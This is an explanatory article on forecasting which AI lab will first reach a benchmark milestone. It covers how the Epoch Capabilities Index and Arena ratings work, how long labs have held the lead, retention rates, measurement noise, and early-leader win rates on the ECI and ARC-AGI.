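# Forecasting which AI lab will first reach a benchmark milestone

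## What does it mean for a lab to be first to a benchmark milestone?

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A milestone is a stated score on a stated benchmark, such as 50% on ARC-AGI-3, where AI agents play unfamiliar games and score points for learning the rules efficiently. Forecasting sites and prediction markets often post questions about which lab will reach a given milestone first. A lab here means a company or group that trains its own leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The answer depends on which lab has the best models, how models are measured, and when labs release them.

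### Why one model has several scores

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. Some benchmark maintainers run every model themselves, while others collect scores that the labs report. If the maintainers publish the tasks (a public test set), anyone can run the benchmark, but a lab may also have trained its model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Many maintainers therefore keep a hidden test set. A semi-private set contains tasks that the maintainers never publish but show to models during official testing.

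To take a test, a model usually needs a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is software that gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A harness may also provide tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, which can greatly improve the same model's performance. One way to make scores more comparable is to give every model the same harness. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the research organisation Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and set every model to maximum reasoning effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%.

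Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Published comparisons sometimes test models at different settings. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported a tie for first place on a coding index between Claude Opus 5 at "xhigh" and GPT-5.6 Sol at "max".

The number of attempts allowed also matters. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each try, and the scoring rule requires only one success in five independent tries, its chance rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Careful benchmark keepers state which rule they use. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported single-attempt scores on a software engineering benchmark, with a margin of error for every model and the effort setting for most. Fable 5 scored 65.5%, give or take 6.2 points, and its lead was far too large to be noise. The models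 in third, fourth and fifth place were within 0.7 points of each other, with margins of more than 6 points, so their order meant very little.

A product sold under one name can use more than one model, which complicates its score. Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes one set of tests in which Fable 5 had a pass rate of 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall, which put it behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. Switching the safeguards off would give a different score, but for a version that the public cannot use.

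### How the ECI combines many benchmarks

Most benchmarks last only months or a few years before several models score close to 100% and the benchmark can no longer separate them. One response is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI estimates a single capability number for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and they assume that

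expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If α × (C − D) is 1, the expected score is 73%, and if it is 2, 88%. The curve flattens near the top, so a large gain in capability may add only a few points on an easy benchmark. The same model can score very differently on two benchmarks for this reason. GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath's private problems, in data from Epoch AI.

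A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. For the original paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. The units are arbitrary, and only the gaps between models are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

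Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across effort settings and excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores. A model's ECI therefore reflects something like its best performance, combined across several settings.

A single number also hides specialisation, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. So the lab at the top of the ECI is not necessarily the favourite on a given benchmark.

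For a forecaster, the more awkward property is that the fit covers all the data at once. When new models and results arrive, Epoch AI refits the index, and old scores can move even for models whose own results have not changed. The top of the table in 2026 shows how much this can matter:

| When | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 161 | 160 | Anthropic |
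| July 2026 | 161.00 | 161.29 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 162.48 | 161.71 | Anthropic |

The June figures come from the news site ProPakistani, the July ones from Epoch AI, and the September ones from a later Epoch AI analysis. Both models had been on sale since June, and their order changed twice, which is not surprising because their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The changes matter for a question about which lab was first to an ECI of 161. In June the answer was Anthropic. By July, GPT-5.5 Pro was also above 161, and the answer became OpenAI, which had released that model in April, about seven weeks before Fable 5 came out.

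### How the Arena score turns votes into a ranking

The Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) ranks models by people's preferences. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests that gives each competitor a rating. It chooses the ratings that best account for all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more. The method assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C, even if A and C have never met.

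The gap between two ratings converts into an expected win rate. With the usual chess-style scale, which *Foundation Model Engineering* sets out, the formula is

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A model can rank first on LMArena and still lose nearly half its contests with the runner-up. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, includes an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 and OpenAI's o3 scores 1079. That 45-point gap gives Gemini an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)), or about 56%, counting a tie as half a win. A 10-point gap gives 51%, and a 400-point gap gives 91%.

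Small gaps can also be pure chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A lab can benefit from this luck by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best one. The same researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which is the range of ranks it considers plausible given the model's score.

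The ECI excludes ratings of this kind because its method requires scores between 0% and 100%. The two rankings therefore use separate evidence and can have different leaders on the same day.

### Leading, passing first and passing in time

Forecasters easily confuse three questions: which lab leads on a given date, which lab first passes a given score, and whether any lab passes it by a deadline. In an invented example, the labs are Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the milestone is 50%. On 1 March, the date of the forecast, Alder's best model scores 42%, Birch's 36% and Cedar's 33%. Three releases follow that year.

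| Release date | Lab | Score | Leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Alder | 47% | Alder |
| 8 October | Birch | 53% | Birch |
| 2 November | Cedar | 58% | Cedar |

Cedar leads on 31 December, Birch is the first lab to pass 50%, and no lab passes 50% by 30 September. These are answers to three different questions, and Alder, which led when the forecaster started, is not the answer to any of them. Real questions often combine two of these. "Which lab will be first to pass 50% by 30 September?" has a fourth possible answer, "none of the three", which would have been correct here.

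The example also shows the difference between a model lead and a lab lead. A model lead lasts until any other model beats the top score, even one from the same lab, while a lab lead lasts until another lab takes the top score. Alder's May release ended its older model's lead, but Alder kept the lab lead until October. Real labs also overtake their own models. In the ECI data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, OpenAI held the lab lead from April to November 2025 with four successive models: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

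A reversal happens when the lead passes from one lab to another, or when a lab that was behind at the time of the forecast reaches the milestone first. Birch's release was a reversal in both senses. Cedar's release was a reversal only in the first sense, because the milestone had already been reached.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If the early leader had reached the milestone first in 12 of 20 similar races, the base rate would be 60%, although people can disagree about which races are similar. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding which answer to a question counts as correct. They need to specify details such as the leaderboard, the permitted harness, which date counts and any tie-break. If Birch had announced its 53% on 29 September and the benchmark's keeper had confirmed it on 8 October, whether anyone met the September deadline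 would depend on the wording of the criteria.

Questions about which lab leads on a single date are especially sensitive to timing. Singh and colleagues report that a Google model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model was first a day later. They suspect that parallel testing of several variants led to such quick changes.

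### Why scores rise in steps

A lab's best public score stays flat between releases and jumps when a better model comes out, so its graph looks like a staircase (a step function). A trend line smooths out these jumps. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of record-setting reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and found an average gain of 14 points a year. That line reaches a score of 152 in late September 2025.

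No actual model passed 152 then. GPT-5 had set the record at 150.00 on 7 August, and GPT-5 Pro raised it to 150.29 on 7 October. On 18 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the record by almost three points to 153.06. This made Google DeepMind, which had last led in April, the first lab past 152, but only if the central estimate is used, because Gemini's 90% uncertainty range ran from 151.28 to 155.05. If the milestone had been 154, OpenAI would have been first, with GPT-5.2 Pro reaching 155.07 on 11 December.

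Those two releases came 23 days apart. If Google DeepMind had held Gemini 3 Pro back until Christmas, OpenAI would have been first past 152 as well, even though Gemini would have been just as capable. Forecasting the first lab therefore means estimating how high each competitor's next model will score and when it will come out. A lab with a stronger model in testing can still lose to a rival that releases a weaker one first, provided the weaker model reaches the milestone.

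## How long does a lab stay in the lead?

Since early 2024, the median time holding the top ECI score has been about seven weeks for a model and about eleven for a lab. Labs' leads have varied widely in that period. OpenAI has had leads of 180, 194 and 216 days, while Google DeepMind has twice lost the lead after just over three weeks.

### How long individual models have led

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a study of ECI leads in its 8 July issue. Epoch AI ordered the models by release date, picked out each one that scored higher than every model before it, and counted the days from each of these releases to the next. The count starts with OpenAI's GPT-4 because earlier models have too few benchmark results for reliable scores.

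GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No later model has lasted 100 days. These are the six longest leads:

| Model | Lab | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
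| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The scores published with the study give only 16 leaders, because Claude Fable 5 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, but the median is still about seven weeks.

The study has some limits, most of which Epoch AI points out. It ranks models by their central estimates, so a lead ends whether the next model scores 0.3 points higher or 6. Several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The last lead was still running when the data ended, so its measured length is a minimum. Models from before 2023 may have had long leads too, although Epoch AI thinks this unlikely.

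The study also uses scores as they stood in mid-2026 and starts each lead on the model's release date, but people at the time had to wait for test results. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the post about its ECI record that ProPakistani quotes is dated 16 June.

### How long labs have led

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, which put Fable 5 back in first place, a new model took the top score 17 times after GPT-4. The lead passed to a different lab in nine of those cases, and OpenAI replaced its own model in the other eight.

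Grouping the models by lab gives this record:

| Lab | Models that held the top score | Lead began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
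| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September |

The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is debatable. The lead-length study uses 25 March 2025, when Google DeepMind released an experimental version, while the September data give 31 March. The later date would make OpenAI's lead 200 days and Google DeepMind's 16.

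OpenAI held the top score for 1,014 of the 1,267 days in the table, or 80%. The only other labs to lead were Anthropic, for 16% of the days, and Google DeepMind, for 4%. OpenAI's long leads came from frequent releases as well as strong models. During its 216-day lead, none of its four record-setting models held the top score for more than 61 days. A forecaster who looked only at how long each model led would have expected OpenAI to fall behind much sooner than it did.

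Excluding GPT-4's exceptional year in the lead, the eight completed lab leads lasted a median of 78 days and a mean of 104. A forecast will usually be made during a longer lead than that, because long leads cover more days. The lead under way on a randomly chosen day between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026 lasted 158 days on average from start to finish, with about half of that time still remaining.

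The record stops at 1 September and does not include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the newer flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI had on the market by 4 September.

### How often the leader is still ahead later

A retention rate is the share of cases in which the lab leading on one date still leads a stated number of months later. It addresses a forecaster's question more directly than a median does. One way to calculate it is to record the leader on the first day of every month from March 2024 to September 2026, then check whether the same lab leads one, three and six months after each date.

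| Months later | Same lab leads on both dates | Same lab leads throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22 of 30 (73%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Three | 15 of 28 (54%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Six | 14 of 25 (56%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

The six-month rate in the middle column is no lower than the three-month rate because OpenAI kept losing the lead and regaining it. For example, it led on 1 November 2025 and 1 February 2026, but Google DeepMind led for 23 days in between. The same lab led throughout only one of the 25 six-month periods, May to November 2025.

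The relevant column depends on the question. A temporary loss of the lead doesn't affect the answer to "Which lab will lead on 1 June?", but a three-week loss can change the answer to "Which lab will be first past this score?", as it did when Gemini 3 Pro became the first model past 152.

The rates also differ greatly between labs:

| Months later | Leader was OpenAI | Leader was Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
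|---|---|---|
| One | 17 of 21 (81%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Three | 14 of 21 (67%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Six | 13 of 18 (72%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

In the one case where Anthropic led at both ends of a six-month period, from March to September 2024, OpenAI led for 72 days in between.

These figures are imprecise because the periods overlap, so a single long lead is counted many times. The lead changed hands only eight times across the 30 monthly comparisons, and the right-hand column of the second table is based on very few separate leads. OpenAI's record of regaining the lead also comes from a time when it released more record-setting models than its rivals did, so the old rates will be a poor guide if that changes. Including GPT-4's long lead would raise the overall rates to 78%, 62% and 58%, but competition was much weaker in 2023, so the later period is probably the better starting point.

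### How noise creates false reversals

When two labs' best models are close in capability, a small error in either ECI estimate can put the wrong lab first. If a later refit corrects the error, the lead appears to change even though neither lab has released anything.

The clearest case is Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which swapped places twice between June and September 2026. They were never more than about a point apart in those months, yet GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by more than two points, from 159.35 in Epoch AI's late-May comparison of open and closed models to 161.71 by September.

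The published uncertainty ranges give a rough idea of how much the September lead means. Fable 5's 90% range was 159.33 to 165.76, and GPT-5.5 Pro's was 158.95 to 164.88. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each score has a standard deviation (a typical error) of about 1.9 points, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2.7. A measured lead of 0.77 points then implies about a 61% chance that Fable 5 is really the more capable model. The two scores probably share some of their errors, since they come from the same statistical fit, which would make the chance somewhat higher but still far from certain.

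Recent models' scores change the most. Between July and September, o1's score changed by 0.07 points and GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.35, while Fable 5's rose by 1.48. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose even more. Smol AI, a news digest, reported a first score of 159 in July, two points behind Fable 5, and by September it had reached 161.59, almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro. This makes the lead harder to forecast, because the top-ranked models are usually the newest.

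Most past changes of lead were also fairly close. In the September data, the new leader's 90% range was entirely above the previous leader's in only two of the 17 successions, when o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and when o1 passed o1-mini. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no ranges because Epoch AI uses their scores to fix the scale.) The other 15 changes may still be real, since two ranges can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, but the exact dates in the table of lab leads are somewhat uncertain.

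A simple check is to require a new leader to beat its rivals by at least one point. Claude 3 Opus would not qualify, because it beat GPT-4 by only 0.32 points, and neither would Fable 5. OpenAI's first lead would then last 464 days instead of 352, and its most recent one would last at least 264 days. The lead would pass between labs six times instead of nine. The other lab leads would not change.

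Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one ECI point, but this single result has a large effect on the retention rates and on forecasts based on them. If GPT-5.5 Pro had stayed just ahead, OpenAI would have led without a break from December 2025 to September 2026. The one-month rate would rise from 73% to 77%, the three-month rate from 54% to 64%, and the six-month rate from 56% to 68%.

Noise can hide real reversals too. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it scored 146.91, only 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro. A slightly different set of benchmarks might have given xAI the lead for 29 days, until GPT-5 came out, and split OpenAI's 216-day lead in two. The scores were also close on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Codex was ahead by just 0.3 points in the July data.

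Google DeepMind's 23-day lead in late 2025 also depends on which version of the index is used. An older table, from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, gave Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points and GPT-5.2 152.03, with one score for both the ordinary and Pro versions of GPT-5.2. In that table, Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead after GPT-5.2 came out. Later versions of the index scored GPT-5.2 Pro separately and put it first, which ended Google DeepMind's lead after 23 days.

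### Leads on the Arena and Artificial Analysis

The Arena leaderboard seems to change leaders more often than the ECI. In an article for the news site Aigazine, Peter Smith reported that the average top model stays in first place for about 35 days, and credited the figure to an LMArena analysis of every leading model since mid-2023. The mean model lead on the ECI since February 2024 is about 52 days. According to Smith, most former Arena leaders drop out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in around seven.

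The 35-day figure is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's study. Smith doesn't list the leaders or any dates, so readers cannot check the average or use it to work out how long labs stayed in the lead. If one lab often replaced its own model in first place, as OpenAI did on the ECI, the average lab lead on the Arena would be longer than 35 days.

The evidence is better for one week in November 2024, when Singh and colleagues documented first place on the Arena passing from Google to OpenAI and back. The lead on the ECI did not change that week. OpenAI's o1-mini held it from September to December, with Google DeepMind's best model about four points behind. A forecast should therefore use the history of the leaderboard named in the question.

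Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that, like the ECI, combines several benchmarks. Anthropic alone held first place in July 2026, when *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5. Six weeks later, in early September, Anthropic shared the lead with OpenAI, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scoring 53 on version 4.3 of the index.

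The new leaders scored lower than Opus 5 had in July because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Version 4.3 uses a newer edition of Terminal-Bench and adds a benchmark on automating workflows. Opus 5's own score fell to 51. Comparing the July and September scores would suggest that the best models had become worse. A history of leads on this index is therefore reliable only within a single version, or if someone rescores the old models on the new tests.

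The two indexes had the same top two labs in early September, but the rest of their rankings differed. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third and Google seventh, while Epoch AI's data from 1 September had Meta eighth and Google fourth. Part of the difference arose because Artificial Analysis had tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, while Epoch AI's table stopped at version 1.2. Anthropic's Fable 5 was ahead of its Opus 5 on the ECI but a point behind it on the Intelligence Index.

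### The longer US lead over China

The United States has a much more stable lead than any single lab. Epoch AI found that American labs had developed every model at the top of the ECI since 2023, and this was still true in the September 2026 data. (The study counts Google DeepMind as American, although its table lists the lab under both the United States and the United Kingdom.) Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14.

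The average gap of seven months between American and Chinese labs is about as long as OpenAI's 216-day lead, the longest any lab has held since GPT-4. But a lab loses its lead as soon as a rival scores higher, whereas the gap between countries is the time Chinese labs take to catch up with a given American model. By then, American labs have usually released a better one. DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-mini in January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini's release, but OpenAI had released o1 in the meantime, and R1 was still about three points below the top score.

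The most recent figures are close to the short end of the range. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese lab Moonshot on 16 July 2026, scored 157.33. That put it above GPT-5.3 Codex, which was 161 days old, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 133 days old, so the best Chinese model was then between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The gap grows daily until a Chinese lab releases a better model. By 1 September, no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then 180 days old.

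These gaps also depend on the version of the index. In the September data, the first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, 18 months after GPT-4's release, compared with a maximum gap of 14 months in the earlier study. The scores may also understate the true gap, because many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers tune such models more aggressively for benchmarks. But a high score counts toward a milestone whether or not it reflects general ability, so a Chinese lab's chances of being first may be better on a single popular benchmark than on the ECI.

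## How often does the early leader reach the milestone first?

Judging by the ECI, the early leader reaches the milestone first about half the time. The lab that led when the record was halfway to the milestone reached it first in eight of 14 races that ended in 2024 and 2025, or 57%. That figure is fragile, because raising every milestone by one point lowers it to 43%.

No one seems to have published a count of how often the early leader reaches a benchmark milestone first. The count in this section uses scores and release dates from an Epoch AI table of models released up to December 2025.

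### The rules of the count

A lab reaches a milestone score when one of its models scores at or above it. The winner is the first lab to do so under the benchmark maintainer's rules, and its margin is the number of days until a second lab reaches the same score. The early leader is the lab that held the record when the best score first reached halfway to the milestone.

On a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, the halfway point is half the milestone, so 25% for a milestone of 50%. ECI units are arbitrary, so progress on ECI is measured from GPT-4's score of 125.80 instead. Halfway to 150 is then (125.80 + 150) / 2, or 137.90. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to pass that score, so OpenAI is the early leader in the race to 150.

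The milestones are all the even scores from 126, just above GPT-4, to 152. Regular spacing avoids favoring the races that people remember, but it lets one strong release win several races at once, as o1 did in December 2024.

### Fourteen races on the ECI

| Milestone | Early leader, and when it got halfway | Winner | Date reached | Margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Anthropic, Feb 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus (126.57) | 29 Feb 2024 | 40 |
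| 128 | OpenAI, Apr 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o (128.33) | 13 May 2024 | 11 |
| 130 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.32) | 24 May 2024 | 27 |
| 132 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.32) | 24 May 2024 | 111 |
| 134 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini (136.43) | 12 Sep 2024 | 40 |
| 136 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini (136.43) | 12 Sep 2024 | 130 |
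| 138 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | OpenAI, o1 (142.28) | 17 Dec 2024 | 34 |
| 140 | OpenAI, Sep 2024 | OpenAI, o1 (142.28) | 17 Dec 2024 | 69 |
| 142 | OpenAI, Sep 2024 | OpenAI, o1 (142.28) | 17 Dec 2024 | 113 |
| 144 | OpenAI, Sep 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.03) | 9 Apr 2025 | 7 |
| 146 | OpenAI, Sep 2024 | OpenAI, o3 (146.76) | 16 Apr 2025 | 62 |
| 148 | OpenAI, Dec 2024 | OpenAI, o3-pro (148.75) | 10 Jun 2025 | 161 |
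| 150 | OpenAI, Dec 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-5 (150.00) | 7 Aug 2025 | 103 |
| 152 | OpenAI, Dec 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (153.99) | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 |

All six reversals were between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three in each direction. OpenAI won six of the nine races in which it was the early leader. The other labs won two of the five they led early, and in both wins a single release passed the halfway point and the milestone on the same day (Claude 3 Opus at 126 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132). Only OpenAI took an early lead with one model and then won with a later one.

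This makes the early lead less informative than it appears from the 57%. Always picking OpenAI would have been right in nine of the 14 races, one more than picking the early leader. But that rule is easier to choose now than in early 2024, when Anthropic had just ended GPT-4's long lead.

### How uncertain the 57% is

The Wilson interval is a standard way to turn a small count into a range of plausible rates. It needs the observed share *p*, the number of races *n*, and *z*, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

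centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 8/14 and *n* = 14, the interval has a centre of 0.556 and a half-width of 0.230, so the early leader's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 79%.

Even that range is too narrow, because the formula treats the 14 races as independent, but only ten releases won them. One correction is to give each winning release a total weight of one. For example, o1 won three races and OpenAI was the early leader in two of them, so o1 counts as two thirds of a win for the early leader. This gives 6.2 wins out of 10, or 62%, with an interval from 33% to 84%. Some dependence remains, because o1's release also made OpenAI the early leader in the last three races.

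The choice of milestones matters about as much as the small sample. If we use odd scores from 127 to 153 instead of even ones, the early leader wins six of 14 races. For example, GPT-4 Turbo reaches 127 before Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Pro wins at both 151 and 153. Across even and odd milestones together, the early leader wins half of the 28 races.

A single disputed score can also change the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the early leader or the winner in five of the 14 races, but it never leads in Epoch AI's data from September 2026. Without that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the first to reach 130, o1-mini is the first to reach 132, and the early leader wins nine races instead of eight.

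A forecaster could reasonably start from 50%. The evidence is too thin to tell a true rate of 40% from one of 65%.

### Choosing the leader at a different time

The halfway point is only one possible moment at which to name a leader. For the same 14 races, four choices give these results:

| Leader taken | Races that the leader won |
|---|---|
| At the start of the record, March 2023 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
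| When the best score got halfway | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Three months before the milestone | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| The day before the milestone | 6 of 14 (43%) |

More recent leaders won less often, though you would expect them to be a better guide. Each difference is only one race, so the downward trend could easily be chance. The 64% is also just OpenAI's share of the wins, because OpenAI was the only leader at the start of the record.

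Still, the bottom row is a reason for caution. The leader just before a crossing has usually released its best model recently, and its rivals may have their next one almost ready. Google DeepMind held the record on 15 April 2025 with a model that was a week old by the dates in this table, and OpenAI's o3 reached 146 the next day. Just over half of the new record-holders since GPT-4 came from a different lab than the previous one, so knowing the current leader does little to predict which lab will set the next record.

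The three-month result is close to the three-month retention rate of 54%, but both figures draw on many of the same releases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Three races on the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Most forecasting questions name a single benchmark, and ARC-AGI provides three examples of labs racing to a milestone on one. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the benchmark, tests models itself, and publishes its rules, including a $10,000 limit for each test run.

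ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles that people can solve from a few examples. The milestone is 85%, which was the target for ARC Prize's grand prize before any model reached it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 20 December that year, far past the halfway mark of 42.5%. With about 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%, but that run cost far more than the rules allowed. OpenAI reached 85% within the rules almost a year later, with GPT-5.2.

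GPT-5.2 also made OpenAI the early leader on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles. Six days before its release, ARC Prize had named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, with 37.6%. Google then took the record with Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6%, 0.4 points short of the 85% milestone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached exactly 85.0%, which There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* dates to 23 April 2026. OpenAI therefore counts as an early leader that reached the milestone first, although it had temporarily lost the lead. Google would have been first if the milestone had been 84%.

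Anthropic was the early leader in the race to 50% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI reached it first. ARC Prize's *Results* dates Claude Opus 5's score of 30.16% to 24 July 2026 and GPT-6's crossing of 50% to 2 September. Anthropic was also ahead three months before the crossing, when ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record of 1.5% on 1 June.

The early leader therefore won two of the three ARC-AGI races, which gives a Wilson interval of 21% to 94%. Both wins depend on excluding preview results, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as unofficial. A preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.5% on ARC-AGI-2 a few weeks before GPT-5.2 came out. If it counted, Google would have won the first race and been the early leader in the second, and the early leader would have won none of the three.

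### Benchmarks that start near zero

When scores start near zero, a lab with a negligible score can reach the milestone first with a single release. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case of low starting scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, so OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.25 percentage points.

Applying the halfway rule to every round-number milestone from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI-3 gives nine races. In five of them (20%, 30%, 70%, 80% and 90%), a single release passed the halfway point and the milestone together. In the other four, the early leader lost, so no lab took an early lead and then won with a later model. The nine results come from only two releases, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, so they don't amount to a win rate. The result also depends on which milestone is chosen. Changing the milestone from 50% to 61% would make OpenAI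 both early leader and winner, because half of 61% is slightly more than Opus 5 scored.

The ECI climbs more steadily. Only two of the 14 races in the table had a release that passed both points at once.

The logistic curve behind the ECI helps to explain the difference. Rearranging its formula converts a score into a position on the curve's horizontal axis, ln(score / (1 − score)). The ARC-AGI-3 record rose from 1.5% to 7.8%, 30.2% and then 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the last score, which GPT-6 Astra achieved with the standard harness. The three steps added 6, 22 and 33 percentage points, but along the horizontal axis they were roughly equal, at 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4 units. Steady progress along that axis can therefore produce almost no change in the score for months, followed by a sudden jump.

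The distance left to cover from the halfway point also depends on the milestone. Going from 25% to 50% takes 1.1 units on the curve, less than any of those three steps, so the next big release from any lab could be enough. Going from 45% to 90% takes 2.4 units, which will often require more than one release. That gives the early leader more time to improve but also gives its rivals more chances to overtake it. These distances are rough, because real benchmarks don't follow the curve exactly and ARC-AGI-3 also rewards models for using few actions.

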